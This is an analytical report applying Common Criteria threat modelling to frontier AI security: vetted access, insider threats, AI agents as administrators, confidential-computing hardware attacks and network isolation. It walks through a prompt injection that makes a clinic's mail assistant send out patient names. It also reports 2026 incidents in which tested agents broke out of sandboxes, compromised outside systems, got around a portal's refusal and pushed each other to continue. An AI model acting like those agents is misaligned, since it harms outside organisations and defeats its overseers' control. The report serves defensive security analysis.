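Under the Common Criteria, an author could write the vetting as an assumption that all users are vetted professionals without malicious intent. The list of threats would then omit the novice, and no laboratory would check whether the vetting stops 95% of attackers or 75%. Windows 2000's profile similarly assumed cooperative users. The AI Security Institute counts measures that keep threat actors out as *access safeguards*, which the developer should support with evidence, as with any other safeguard. This approach is better whenever the developer does the vetting itself.

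Vetted access is already used for hacking tools. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, to select customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorized work such as penetration testing. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown.

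These customers use the system to produce exploits, so a test that counted every exploit as a failure would make no sense. The threats now come from people who gain or use access dishonestly: an applicant who lies about their employer, an employee of a vetted firm who attacks someone outside their job, or a thief who takes over a vetted account. OpenAI plans to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. Each new customer adds staff and passwords that the security claim depends on.

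### Scenario lists or broad limits

The worked entry covers one kind of person and one kind of harm. A developer could write fifty more like it, or a single broad limit such as "the service shall give nobody meaningful help in causing mass casualties". People who work on misuse disagree about which to rely on.

The main argument for scenarios is that a test can prove them wrong. A red team can test whether it gets the answers within the stated effort, and an outsider can point to a missing entry. A short list can also cover threats it doesn't name. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, such as writing a simple piece of malware. If users can't get the model to help with that, they probably can't get help with harder tasks of the same kind. Omissions may also come to light before they cause much harm. The AI Lab Watch post argues that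 small-scale misuse of a hosted model will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and that the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument seems reasonable for hacking but is weaker for biological weapons, where the first sign might be an outbreak, and it doesn't apply to weights that people have already downloaded.

Supporters of broad limits can reply that a general-purpose model has more harmful uses than any group of experts will think of, and that attackers will look for the ones the experts missed. A broad limit also reveals less to attackers. NIST advises care before sharing detailed scenarios for chemical and biological misuse, since a precise public list could help an attacker. But a laboratory can't fully verify a broad limit, since "meaningful help" is a matter of judgment and testers can't try every kind of attack. A developer that takes the wording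 literally may also block much legitimate work in biology.

Broad limits on actions are easier to check because programs like Nielson's mediators can enforce them. These programs don't stop a user from reading a harmful answer.

An author can include both the broad limit and the scenarios in the problem definition, with the limit as a policy and the scenarios as threats that have measured objectives. The rationale then has to explain why passing the scenarios is good evidence that the policy is met. Clymer and colleagues need the same kind of argument for their claim that their test requests represent what real attackers would ask, and the only evidence they list is "expert assessment". Readers of such a document should therefore check whether it includes the explanation of coverage that NIST asks for and identifies the experts.

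## Assumptions about administrators and insiders

A developer that checks its customers' identities must also decide how far to trust the people who run the service, who can usually access much more than customers can. The standard leaves this decision to whoever writes the specification. Specifications typically assume that administrators follow the stated policies, but they can also list an administrator who violates users' privacy as a threat. One author could therefore assume that an employee who can open customers' conversations will follow policy, while another could list the same employee as a threat agent.

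Assuming that employees are trustworthy leaves the operator to deal with a malicious one. In an example from CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (2022), the environment must ensure that administrative staff "do not behave maliciously", and the operator might respond by writing penalties into employment contracts. No evaluator checks whether the penalties exist or deter anyone. Listing a malicious employee as a threat instead can make the product responsible for stopping them, and a laboratory can then test the product by logging in with a staff account and trying to read a customer's prompts.

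An author can also trust administrators to do some things but not others. For example, a specification might assume that administrators install security updates but list the possibility that they read prompts as a threat. The author then has to state which policies administrators are assumed to follow, because assuming that they follow every policy would rule out the threat.

### Who has administrator power over a hosted model

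CCMB defines an administrator as an "entity" with a level of trust regarding all the policies that the product's security functions implement. Entities include external IT products, so software can be an administrator. But the definition leaves out some dangerous people, so assumptions about administrators don't cover them. For example, a researcher who can read the weights file may have no control over any security policy.

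Access differs between companies, but a hosted model typically has at least five groups to consider:

| Who | Can read | Can copy | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Stored prompts and answers, internal designs | The weights, if their role gives them the file itself | Weights, filters, system prompts, other people's access |
| Cloud provider's staff | Memory and storage of the machines, unless encryption in the hardware prevents it | The same data, including weights in use | Virtualization software, firmware, network settings |
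| Contractors | Conversations they review or handle for support | Whatever their tools display or export | Ratings that feed into training, some account settings |
| Customer's administrators | Their own organization's conversations, if the service offers this | Exports of those conversations, access keys | User accounts, retention periods, connected tools |
| AI agents with credentials | Whatever the credentials open | The same | Code, configuration and sometimes the running service |

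The cloud provider's staff are easy to overlook because they work for another company. Under ND iTC's network device profile, the vendor of a virtual device can either leave the virtualization software outside the target of evaluation and assume that its administrators are honest, or include the software and treat its administrators as device administrators. Including the software means testing it more, but both options assume that the administrators can be trusted.

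According to CCMB, the criteria are suitable for assessing the environment in which a vendor develops a product, but they don't assess the one in which it operates. This distinction, which the standard relies on, is less clear when a developer hosts its own model, because the same engineer may work in both environments. An evaluation could cover how colleagues review that engineer's code but not whether the engineer can read users' conversations.

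### Insider cases and their legal status

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarizes the trial evidence. Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not model weights or user data.

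The legal outcome has changed several times:

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Indictment on four counts of trade-secret theft | Charges only |
| February 2025 | New indictment with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage | Charges only |
| January 29, 2026 | Jury verdict | Guilty on all fourteen counts |
| August 20, 2026 | Judge's ruling after the trial | Acquittal on the seven espionage counts; the seven theft convictions stand |
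| September 1, 2026 | Sentence for the thefts | Twelve months minus one day in prison, then two years of supervised release |

In the August order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, the judge found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the thefts to benefit the Chinese government. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned his company and four others, saying that his company had knowingly engaged in or benefited from trade-secret theft. The sanctions are an executive branch decision, not a court finding, and China's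 commerce ministry rejects them.

As of late October 2026, Ding stands convicted of trade-secret theft but not of espionage, and his appeal is pending. His case is therefore better evidence for including in a threat model an employee who takes secrets to start a business than for including a foreign government's recruit.

Ding's method was simple, but the uploads continued for about a year. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, reports that the judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Checks at hiring probably wouldn't have helped, since Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the first upload. Google also couldn't rely entirely on its building records. Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was in China promoting his company.

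Attack potential helps explain why specification authors like to assume that insiders are honest. Suppose an engineer copies design files that their job already lets them open. The copying takes less than a day (0 points), no special skill (0) and an ordinary laptop (0), and the engineer has unlimited access (0). Even with 7 points for knowledge that the company limits to certain teams, the total falls in the lowest band, Basic. If a specification listed this engineer as a threat agent, almost any product protected only by a login screen would fail to meet it.

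Two older cases involve other kinds of access. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his administrator credentials to copy gigabytes of company data, set some logs to be kept for only one day, and demanded a ransom while helping to investigate the breach. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to six years in prison. In 2010, after the website Gawker reported that a Google engineer had looked through teenagers' accounts, Google confirmed that it had dismissed him for breaking its privacy rules. An employer's decision to dismiss someone has less legal weight than Sharp's guilty plea, but the engineer's reported conduct matches the standard's example of a threat almost exactly.

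### Ways to rely less on honest administrators

A developer can require two people to approve any action that exposes the weights. Suppose it has 50 administrators, and each has a 0.5% chance of being willing to steal them, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

The chance that at least two are willing is about 2.6%, and they would still have to find each other. But a dishonest administrator may not need an accomplice if colleagues are too busy to read every request. If they approve one bad request in ten without reading it, someone who makes ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, unless a refusal leads to an investigation. Two-person approval therefore relies on the second person reading each request. It also relies on whoever maintains the approval software and anyone who can bypass it in an emergency.

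Narrow interfaces to the weights reduce the number of people who need access to the file. An engineer can send the model a prompt or start a training job, but has no command that returns the weights. This works well against casual copying. However, the developer must still trust the people who can change the interface's code or control the machine it runs on, and the interface doesn't protect prompts that staff can read elsewhere.

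Neither measure shows afterwards what an administrator did, which is the purpose of a tamper-evident log. One common design uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The log stores with each entry eᵢ the fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

which depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. If an administrator rewrites entry 500, the fingerprints from there on no longer match, and anyone outside the company who kept a recent one can prove it. A shortened retention period like Sharp's would leave a visible gap, though the missing entries would still be gone. The design relies on the system recording the event in the first place, on an outsider holding the fingerprints, and on somebody reading the log. It also can't tell whether the right person used the credentials, as the allegation about Ding's badge shows.

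CCMB counts timely detection as mitigating a threat if someone can then take appropriate action. A developer that learns a week later that its weights were stolen can do very little.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Another approach is to build a service whose own operators can't read what users send. Apple described the most detailed public example in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024). The service runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. A request takes roughly this path:

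1. Each server produces a signed statement of the software it is running, along with a public encryption key. Dedicated security hardware in the server holds the matching private key.
2. The phone checks that this software appears in a public log, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't remove any undetected. If the software isn't there, the phone won't send the server any data.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. Apple's load balancers, which distribute the requests, don't have the keys.
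4. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. A single-use credential shows that the phone may use the service without showing whose phone it is.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also creates new storage keys at every restart, so nobody can recover leftovers from an earlier session.

Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use. The servers have no remote login and no interactive debugging, even during an outage. They send out only predefined logs and measurements, and engineers can't switch on more detailed logging to investigate a fault.

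The fourth step is there in case an attacker compromises a few servers. If a dishonest employee could route one politician's requests to those servers, a few would be enough to capture that person's data. Because the load balancers have no information about whose request they are handling, the attacker has to compromise many servers to have a good chance of capturing it, which makes discovery more likely.

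Users still have to trust Apple, which makes the servers' chips and writes the phone software that checks them. They also have to trust the relay company not to share what it knows with Apple, and the security hardware to resist attack. A dishonest release engineer could also put a harmful version into the log. Apple promised to publish each version for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update came out, so phones might send data to software that no outsider has examined for up to 90 days. The public log makes such an attack risky for the attacker but doesn't prevent it.

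In Common Criteria terms, Apple replaced the assumption that every administrator is honest with narrower assumptions about manufacturing, software releases and outside inspection. This seems to protect user data better, because fewer people can compromise it and their mistakes leave public evidence. But the design protects only user data. It doesn't stop an employee from copying weights out of the systems used to build the model, or an administrator from shutting the service down.

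Hiding requests from the operator also makes misuse harder to police. The worked example in the previous section relied on banning an account after eight blocked requests. A filter inside a private server could still block each request, but if the credentials don't identify the user, the developer can't count how many came from the same person. A frontier developer that wanted both privacy and enforcement would need a way to count violations without reading conversations or identifying users who haven't broken the rules. Otherwise it has to state in its problem definition which of the two takes priority.

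### AI agents as administrators

The usual assumption that administrators are trained and well-meaning fits employees. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures how much code the agent writes, not how much access it has. If an employee reads and approves every change, the agent resembles an outside contributor with no credentials. But the merged code may include the programs that control who can open the weights file or which prompts are logged, so whoever writes it has some influence over every other protection. Review also gets harder, because if employees still write as much code as before, an 80% share means the same people have five times as much code to check. An agent that deploys a change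 or restarts a server also needs its own credentials, which makes it an administrator under the standard's definition.

The usual grounds for trusting administrators don't apply well to AI agents. An employer can check a person's references and record, but a new version of a model has no record. Penalties in a contract don't deter software. Training makes a model more likely to follow guidance, but text that an agent reads while working can redirect it. In 2026, agents at more than one developer reached outside systems without permission.

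Two-person approval is also weaker if both reviewers are copies of one model. Suppose a hidden instruction in a file fools a reviewer 10% of the time. It would fool two independent reviewers 1% of the time, but it could fool two copies nearly 10% of the time, because whatever fools one will usually fool the other. An approval rule should therefore require the second reviewer to be a human, or at least a quite different system.

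### Software inside the boundary or a threat agent

If an assumption no longer covers agents, the author has two main options. One is to put the agent inside the target. This has the advantage that the standard then forbids any assumption about the agent's behavior, so the developer has to supply evidence, and a laboratory can test the exact version, its tools and its permissions. It also reflects the company's responsibility for an agent it chose and can change. Unlike an employee's motives, which lie outside any product, an agent's instructions and credentials are part of the company's design.

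Testers may treat a component's failures as ordinary defects and measure how often it errs on normal work. An agent that behaves well in 10,000 routine tasks could still fail on a file an attacker wrote to exploit it.

Listing the agent as a threat agent makes the author plan for that failure, with protections that don't depend on the agent behaving well. The same entry can cover a hidden instruction, a mistake or a misaligned model, so it doesn't have to claim that the agent has bad intentions. Supporters of the first option can fairly object that attack potential describes such an agent poorly. An attack that needs an expert (6 points) and knowledge limited to certain teams (7 points) scores 13, or Enhanced-Basic. A product that has to withstand only Basic attacks could pass despite being vulnerable to it, even though an agent on the network may already have both the skill and the knowledge.

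The two options don't exclude each other, and using both is probably best for any agent that can reach weights or user data. The author can put the agent and the software that controls its permissions inside the target, then list the agent's own actions among the threats. For example:

- Threat: an agent with deployment credentials sends customers' prompts outside the company, because of a hidden instruction or its own error.
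- Objective for the system: the service shall give agents only credentials that expire within an hour and can't open prompts or weights.
- Assumption: the employees who set these permissions follow the access policy.

A laboratory can test the objective by taking over the agent's account and trying to open a prompt, without having to predict what the agent would do. The assumption now covers a few employees whom the company can vet, but it would need rewriting if an agent got permission to edit the access rules.

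## Assumptions about physical security and hardware

A technician who opens a server and attaches a device to its circuit board can bypass the access rules enforced by the service's software. Papers often address this attack in one sentence, by assuming that the hardware is physically protected.

### What the assumption lets a designer leave out

ND iTC's profile doesn't require tamper resistance because it assumes that the device is physically protected, including from interference with its connections. The device doesn't have to stop someone with physical access from extracting data or bypassing its other controls. For a virtual device, the assumption extends to the computer it runs on, which may belong to another company. The profile also assumes that administrators will make sure nobody can recover keys or passwords from a device that leaves the site.

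Assuming physical protection is reasonable for a router in a locked room, but a bank card is carried around by its holder and used in other people's card readers. The *Security IC Platform Protection Profile*, written by the industry association Eurosmart for the chips in such cards, therefore lists physical attacks as threats. An attacker may probe the circuits to read data, alter them, force errors with abnormal voltages or temperatures, or deduce secrets from the chip's power consumption. The profile states that "all interactions are assumed to be possible", and it doesn't assume that the packaging around the chip will slow an attacker down. The attacker can be the card's rightful holder, who might want to change a stored balance. The chip has to withstand attackers with High attack potential.

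A server that runs a frontier model sits in a guarded building, like a router in a data center. But developers may also want the server to keep secrets from the people who own the building, much as the chip in a payment card keeps its keys secret from the cardholder.

### Trusted execution environments, step by step

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's data secret from whoever controls the rest of the machine's software. Using one to run workloads is called *confidential computing*. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. According to *Ars Technica* reporting reposted as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), all three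 companies say their products protect data even if an attacker controls the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part.

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in another company's data center without letting that company copy the weights. It sends the weights in encrypted form. The rest typically works like this:

1. The server's processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts everything that machine writes to main memory. The encryption key stays inside the processor, so the data center's administrators see only scrambled data.
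2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, which supplies a signed statement that it is genuine and in confidential mode.
4. The processor issues its own signed statement, with the software's fingerprint and the version of its firmware. This is called *attestation*. The signing key traces back to a certificate from the manufacturer.
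5. The developer's key server, which is somewhere else, checks both statements. If the signatures are valid and the versions are right, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPU and starts answering requests.

No one at the developer needs to see the server. The decision in step 5 depends on signatures, and so does the check a phone makes before sending a request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

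Physical access matters at two points. In step 1, the encrypted data travels between the processor and separate memory modules, which sit in slots that anyone who opens the case can reach. In step 4, the Intel software that certifies the signing key stores its own secrets in the same memory. Someone who gets past the memory encryption may be able to forge the statement that step 5 relies on.

### TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap

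In 2025, researchers published three attacks that do this. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only observe the memory traffic. They work because the encryption on current servers is deterministic. If K is the key, a the memory address and P the data, the processor stores

C = E(K, a, P).

When memory encryption depends only on the key, the address and the data, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer sees two ciphertexts and can often work out which is which from what the program does next, without learning the key. The Battering RAM attack instead makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data.

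| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Interposer built from second-hand electronics | Custom interposer, under €50 | Interposer and an outdated logic analyzer, under $1,000 |
| Access | The memory slots | The server's motherboard | The memory slots, plus control of the operating system's kernel |
| Products | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Servers with DDR4, including Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5; Nvidia's attestation indirectly |
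| What the researchers obtained | A machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes | The ability to read and write protected memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The Battering RAM price comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. The WireTap timing comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes, which presumably excludes preparation.

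TEE.fail matters most for AI because it affects recent servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. They took a key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status, which let them sign statements for software that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, a front end for a language model passed the Nvidia check while running outside any protected environment.

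The company that runs the server already controls the kernel, so an attack that requires kernel control is no harder for it, though the requirement would slow down a burglar. Confidential computing is meant to keep out that company, among others.

A stolen key can also be used away from the machine it came from. The dishonest owner of a data center could buy a similar server, extract its key, and use it to vouch for an unprotected machine. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The assumption of physical protection therefore has to hold for every processor whose signature the key server accepts, including those unknown to the developer.

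Attack potential offers a rough way to compare the physical security of a server and a bank card. If an expert (6 points) spends up to a month reproducing the published attack (4), with public information (0), less than a day at the server (1) and specialized equipment (4), the total is 15, which is rated Moderate. The card's chip has to withstand attacks rated High. The scoring is illustrative, but a server holding a very valuable model may well be less resistant to physical attack than a bank card.

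### What the manufacturers said, and what a buyer could know

Intel and AMD both replied that their products' protections don't cover such physical attacks. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that it had stated this limit in a 2021 publication and didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because its technical paper on SEV-SNP already excludes physical attacks.

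So a buyer could have learned about the exclusion from the technical papers, but not from a remote data center's attestation. The signed statement identifies software and firmware, but it doesn't show whether the server is in a guarded hall or in someone's home. The vulnerability catalog wouldn't have helped much either if the manufacturer doesn't publish an entry. Even a buyer who knew about the exclusion had little reason to think the attack was cheap. Chuang and colleagues report that operators of real services had often dismissed physical attacks as needing expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

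Intel says that those who rely on attestation "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". This reliance on physical protection partly defeats the purpose of confidential computing, because a developer that uses it to avoid trusting the data center's owner still has to trust the owner's guards and repair staff.

The remaining protection is still useful. It is meant to stop outsiders who take over the operating system and administrators who log in remotely, and far more people can do those things than can open a particular server. The manufacturers used weaker encryption so that they could protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but could encrypt only 512 MB of memory. The server version supports up to 1 TB, and large models need that kind of capacity.

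### Fixes and new results in 2026

Software updates can't make the memory encryption on current processors non-deterministic. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine that way, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), a paper on defenses, concludes that a fix needs new hardware. Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode, but Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, not against those that only observe.

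Most practical work has therefore gone into establishing where a server is and who is responsible for it. Some services that had relied on attestation alone now also check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, an approach that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls "data center execution assurance". A stricter option is an allow-list of individual processors at sites known to be secure. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse machines. It also notes that tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better because someone has to install the interposer by hand.

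These measures all narrow the set of processors that a key server accepts. They also bring back the need to trust someone's word that a particular processor is in a particular building, though that claim is fairly specific and an auditor can check it.

Physical security alone doesn't guarantee that attestation keys are safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it could presumably sign statements that appear to come from a fully patched machine. Milan is an older generation, and the result doesn't show that newer ones have the same flaw.

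### Certified card terminals, 2008

Listing physical attacks as threats and paying for an evaluation isn't always enough either. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two card terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed a Visa evaluation, and the Ingenico had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

A terminal could pass Visa's scheme by meeting any one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing device triggered detection, took more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. The researchers found that neither terminal met any of the four. They bought the terminals online for under $20 each and intercepted card details and PINs with a bent paperclip on one and a needle on the other. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice.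 They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC program, capturing a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

Most of the individual protections worked as intended. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening and a fine sensor mesh against drilling, and both terminals guarded the cryptographic keys of banks and merchants fairly well. But the card and the terminal exchanged the customer's PIN unencrypted, over a line that an attacker could reach. Drimer and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the parts fitted together and to the incentives of those involved. Merchants bought terminals from a list that banks had approved, while customers often took the blame for fraud.

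This failure differs from the one in confidential computing, where Intel and AMD excluded physical attackers, so their claims don't cover a server that an attacker physically controls. The Ingenico's Common Criteria profile explicitly required the terminal to resist PIN-tapping devices, and the terminal didn't. In the earlier notation for a certificate's claim, the servers had a false E, the condition on the environment, and the terminal had a false R, the part the laboratory had examined. An author who moves physical attacks from the assumptions to the threats therefore also needs an evaluation that tests the whole device, and has to name every asset, because an AI server that protects its signing keys well could still expose customers' prompts.

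### Writing something better than "physically protected"

The phrase "the server is physically protected" leaves out who protects it, from whom, and when. The clearest example is a customer-hosted deployment, where the customer guards the building and may also be the party the developer wants to keep away from the weights.

Eurosmart's profile divides the chip's life into phases and handles them differently. The laboratory examines the manufacturer's own design and production sites. The profile then assumes that other companies keep the chip safe while they package it and load it with personal data. Once a consumer has the card, physical attacks become threats that the chip has to withstand. A similar division for a server might look like this:

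| Stage | Who can touch the server | Treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transport | Builder's staff, carriers | Assumption | Serial numbers, and an inspection of the memory slots on arrival |
| Normal operation | Named staff at a named site | Assumption about those staff; everyone else is a threat | Entry logs, camera records, an outside audit |
| Repair | Technicians, often from another company | Threat: a technician adds an interposer | Two people present, and a second inspection before the server gets the weights' key again |
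| Disposal | Recycling company | Assumption | Records of destroyed drives and of the processor's removal from the allow-list |

Tamper-evident seals are cheap, but Drimer and colleagues warn that they have very little value if nobody has trained users to recognize a broken one.

For a model on 400 rented servers, the author could replace the usual phrase with three entries:

- Threat: someone who has extracted an attestation key from a processor outside the site uses it to obtain the weights' decryption key.
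- Objective for the system: the key server shall send the decryption key only to processors on a list of those in the 400 servers, and shall suspend a processor whenever anyone opens its server.
- Assumption: the 400 servers are in one locked hall of a named data center; only 12 named employees can enter alone; and no one opens a server without a second person from a different company.

A laboratory can test the objective by presenting a correctly signed statement from a processor that isn't on the list. It can't test the assumption, but an auditor can check it by visiting the hall, counting the servers and comparing the entry logs with the 12 names. The developer would still need to watch for attacks like the one on Milan, and remove a generation of processors from the list if someone learns to extract its keys using software alone.

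## Assumptions about network isolation, tools and outside content

Locking the server hall does not control what arrives over the network. Specifications usually cover this with a connectivity assumption, which states what the target is connected to. The Common Criteria's example is that the target will "not be connected to an untrusted network". The profile for Windows 2000 had a slightly looser version.

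For some products, the assumption of network isolation can stay true for decades. A factory press controller, for example, may have a single cable that runs to the control room, and an auditor can trace it. For a frontier model that browses, runs code or reads messages, the assumption becomes false as soon as someone uses the model normally.

### What tools connect a model to

On its own, a language model only turns text into text. A *tool* is a program the model can call to do something else, such as open a web page. Most tools let in content from unvetted people, and most also let the model send data out.

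| Tool | What comes in | What can go out |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Text from whoever runs the website | Page requests, search terms, form entries |
| Code execution | Software packages, data files | Whatever the code can send through a permitted service |
| Mailbox | Text from anyone who knows the address | Replies, attachments, invitations |

Browsing can send data out as well as bring it in, because a browser has to send a request to get a page and many sites let visitors write to them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on it. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly.

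An author can replace the false assumption with a narrower one, such as "the assistant connects only to the company's mail server". A firewall can make this true, but the restriction doesn't limit what strangers write in their messages.

### One message, from inbox to outbox

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic uses the mail assistant from the earlier sections. The clinic's firewall lets the assistant connect only to the clinic's server, which holds its mail and calendar. A stranger emails to ask about opening hours and, further down in the message, tells the assistant to attach this week's appointment list to its reply.

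1. The server accepts the message, as it would from any new patient.
2. A receptionist asks the assistant to answer the morning's mail. The application code puts her request, the system prompt and the stranger's message into the model's context.
3. The model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction. It asks for the appointment list and writes a reply with the list attached.
4. The application code carries out both steps with the receptionist's permissions.
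5. The server delivers the reply, and the stranger now has the names of the week's patients.

*Prompt injection* occurs when someone places text where a model will read it and the model follows it as an instruction, even though the text's author has no authority to give one. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around the safeguards, prompt injection makes the user the victim.

The connectivity assumption held at every step, since the assistant connected only to the permitted server. In the log, a receptionist's account answers an inquiry. A list of approved addresses might not help either, because the assistant's job includes replying to new patients.

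The leak was possible only because the same assistant read outside text, had access to private data and could send mail. The clinic could remove one of these abilities, for example by blocking calendar access for the assistant that answers strangers. That assistant then couldn't offer anyone an appointment unless a small program passed it a list of free times without names. Restricting access this way is more work than buying a better filter, but it's a fixed rule that a laboratory can check.

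### Attackers who adapt

Defenses such as training and input filters reduce the share of hostile messages that work. But developers often measure this reduction with a fixed set of messages, while an attacker can change the wording after every failure.

The attacker can open their own account with the same assistant, try variations there until one works, and send the clinic only that version. The clinic then sees a single message, so a limit on suspicious messages per sender wouldn't stop the attack.

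Adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve defenses in the study that Zhou and colleagues cite. Suppose an attacker sends one message to each of 500 clinics that use the same assistant. Five clinics would lose their appointment lists if 1% of the messages worked, and 450 would if 90% worked.

Some newer evidence comes from agents that influenced one another during the Hugging Face incident, described below. The agents were under evaluation and exchanged messages on a board that nobody at the company had set up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that they didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

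This suggests that untrusted text needn't come from an obvious stranger, although it wasn't a test of a defense and no outsider wrote the messages. OpenAI now plans to train agents to withstand hostile messages on unverified channels, so it presumably doesn't consider its current models robust enough.

An author should therefore assume that some injected instructions will work, and write objectives for the tools that limit the damage.

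### The isolation failures of 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a target in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where its actions shouldn't affect anything real. They switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model can do without them, so isolation has to prevent much of the harm that those safeguards would prevent in a public product.

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that models being tested had entered other organizations' systems. The table also includes the Medicare case, which involved a research task with internet access instead of a sealed test.

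| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Meta and Google | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | The agents overcame a barrier | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration, according to press reports | The agent got around the portal's refusal |
| What people believed about the environment | Agents couldn't reach the internet or one another | The model had no internet access | The test would stay inside its environment | No sign that anyone believed the agent was offline |
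| What was true | Agents could reach both through a shared service | The machines had live internet access | The models could reach real companies | The agent was doing research on the internet |
| Who was responsible for checking | OpenAI | Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular | Irregular ran the tests; the developers relied on it | OpenAI for its agent, Services Australia for its portal |
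| Consequence | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems | Models entered three organizations' systems | Meta's model entered one organization's systems, Google's entered three | The agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records |
| Later change | Layered isolation, regular testing, a 30-minute rule for pausing | More monitoring, stricter checks on vendors | Irregular promised a report on safer testing; Google changed its testing process | A government taskforce and review; a plan to move the data to a newer platform |

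### Hugging Face and a barrier that failed

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from outside. The isolation held only if agents could use the service for nothing else. It's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had written this assumption down. The agents broke the isolation by exploiting flaws in the service, some of them previously unknown.

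OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances there were to notice:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking evaluation |
| July 5 | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down |
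| July 7 | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
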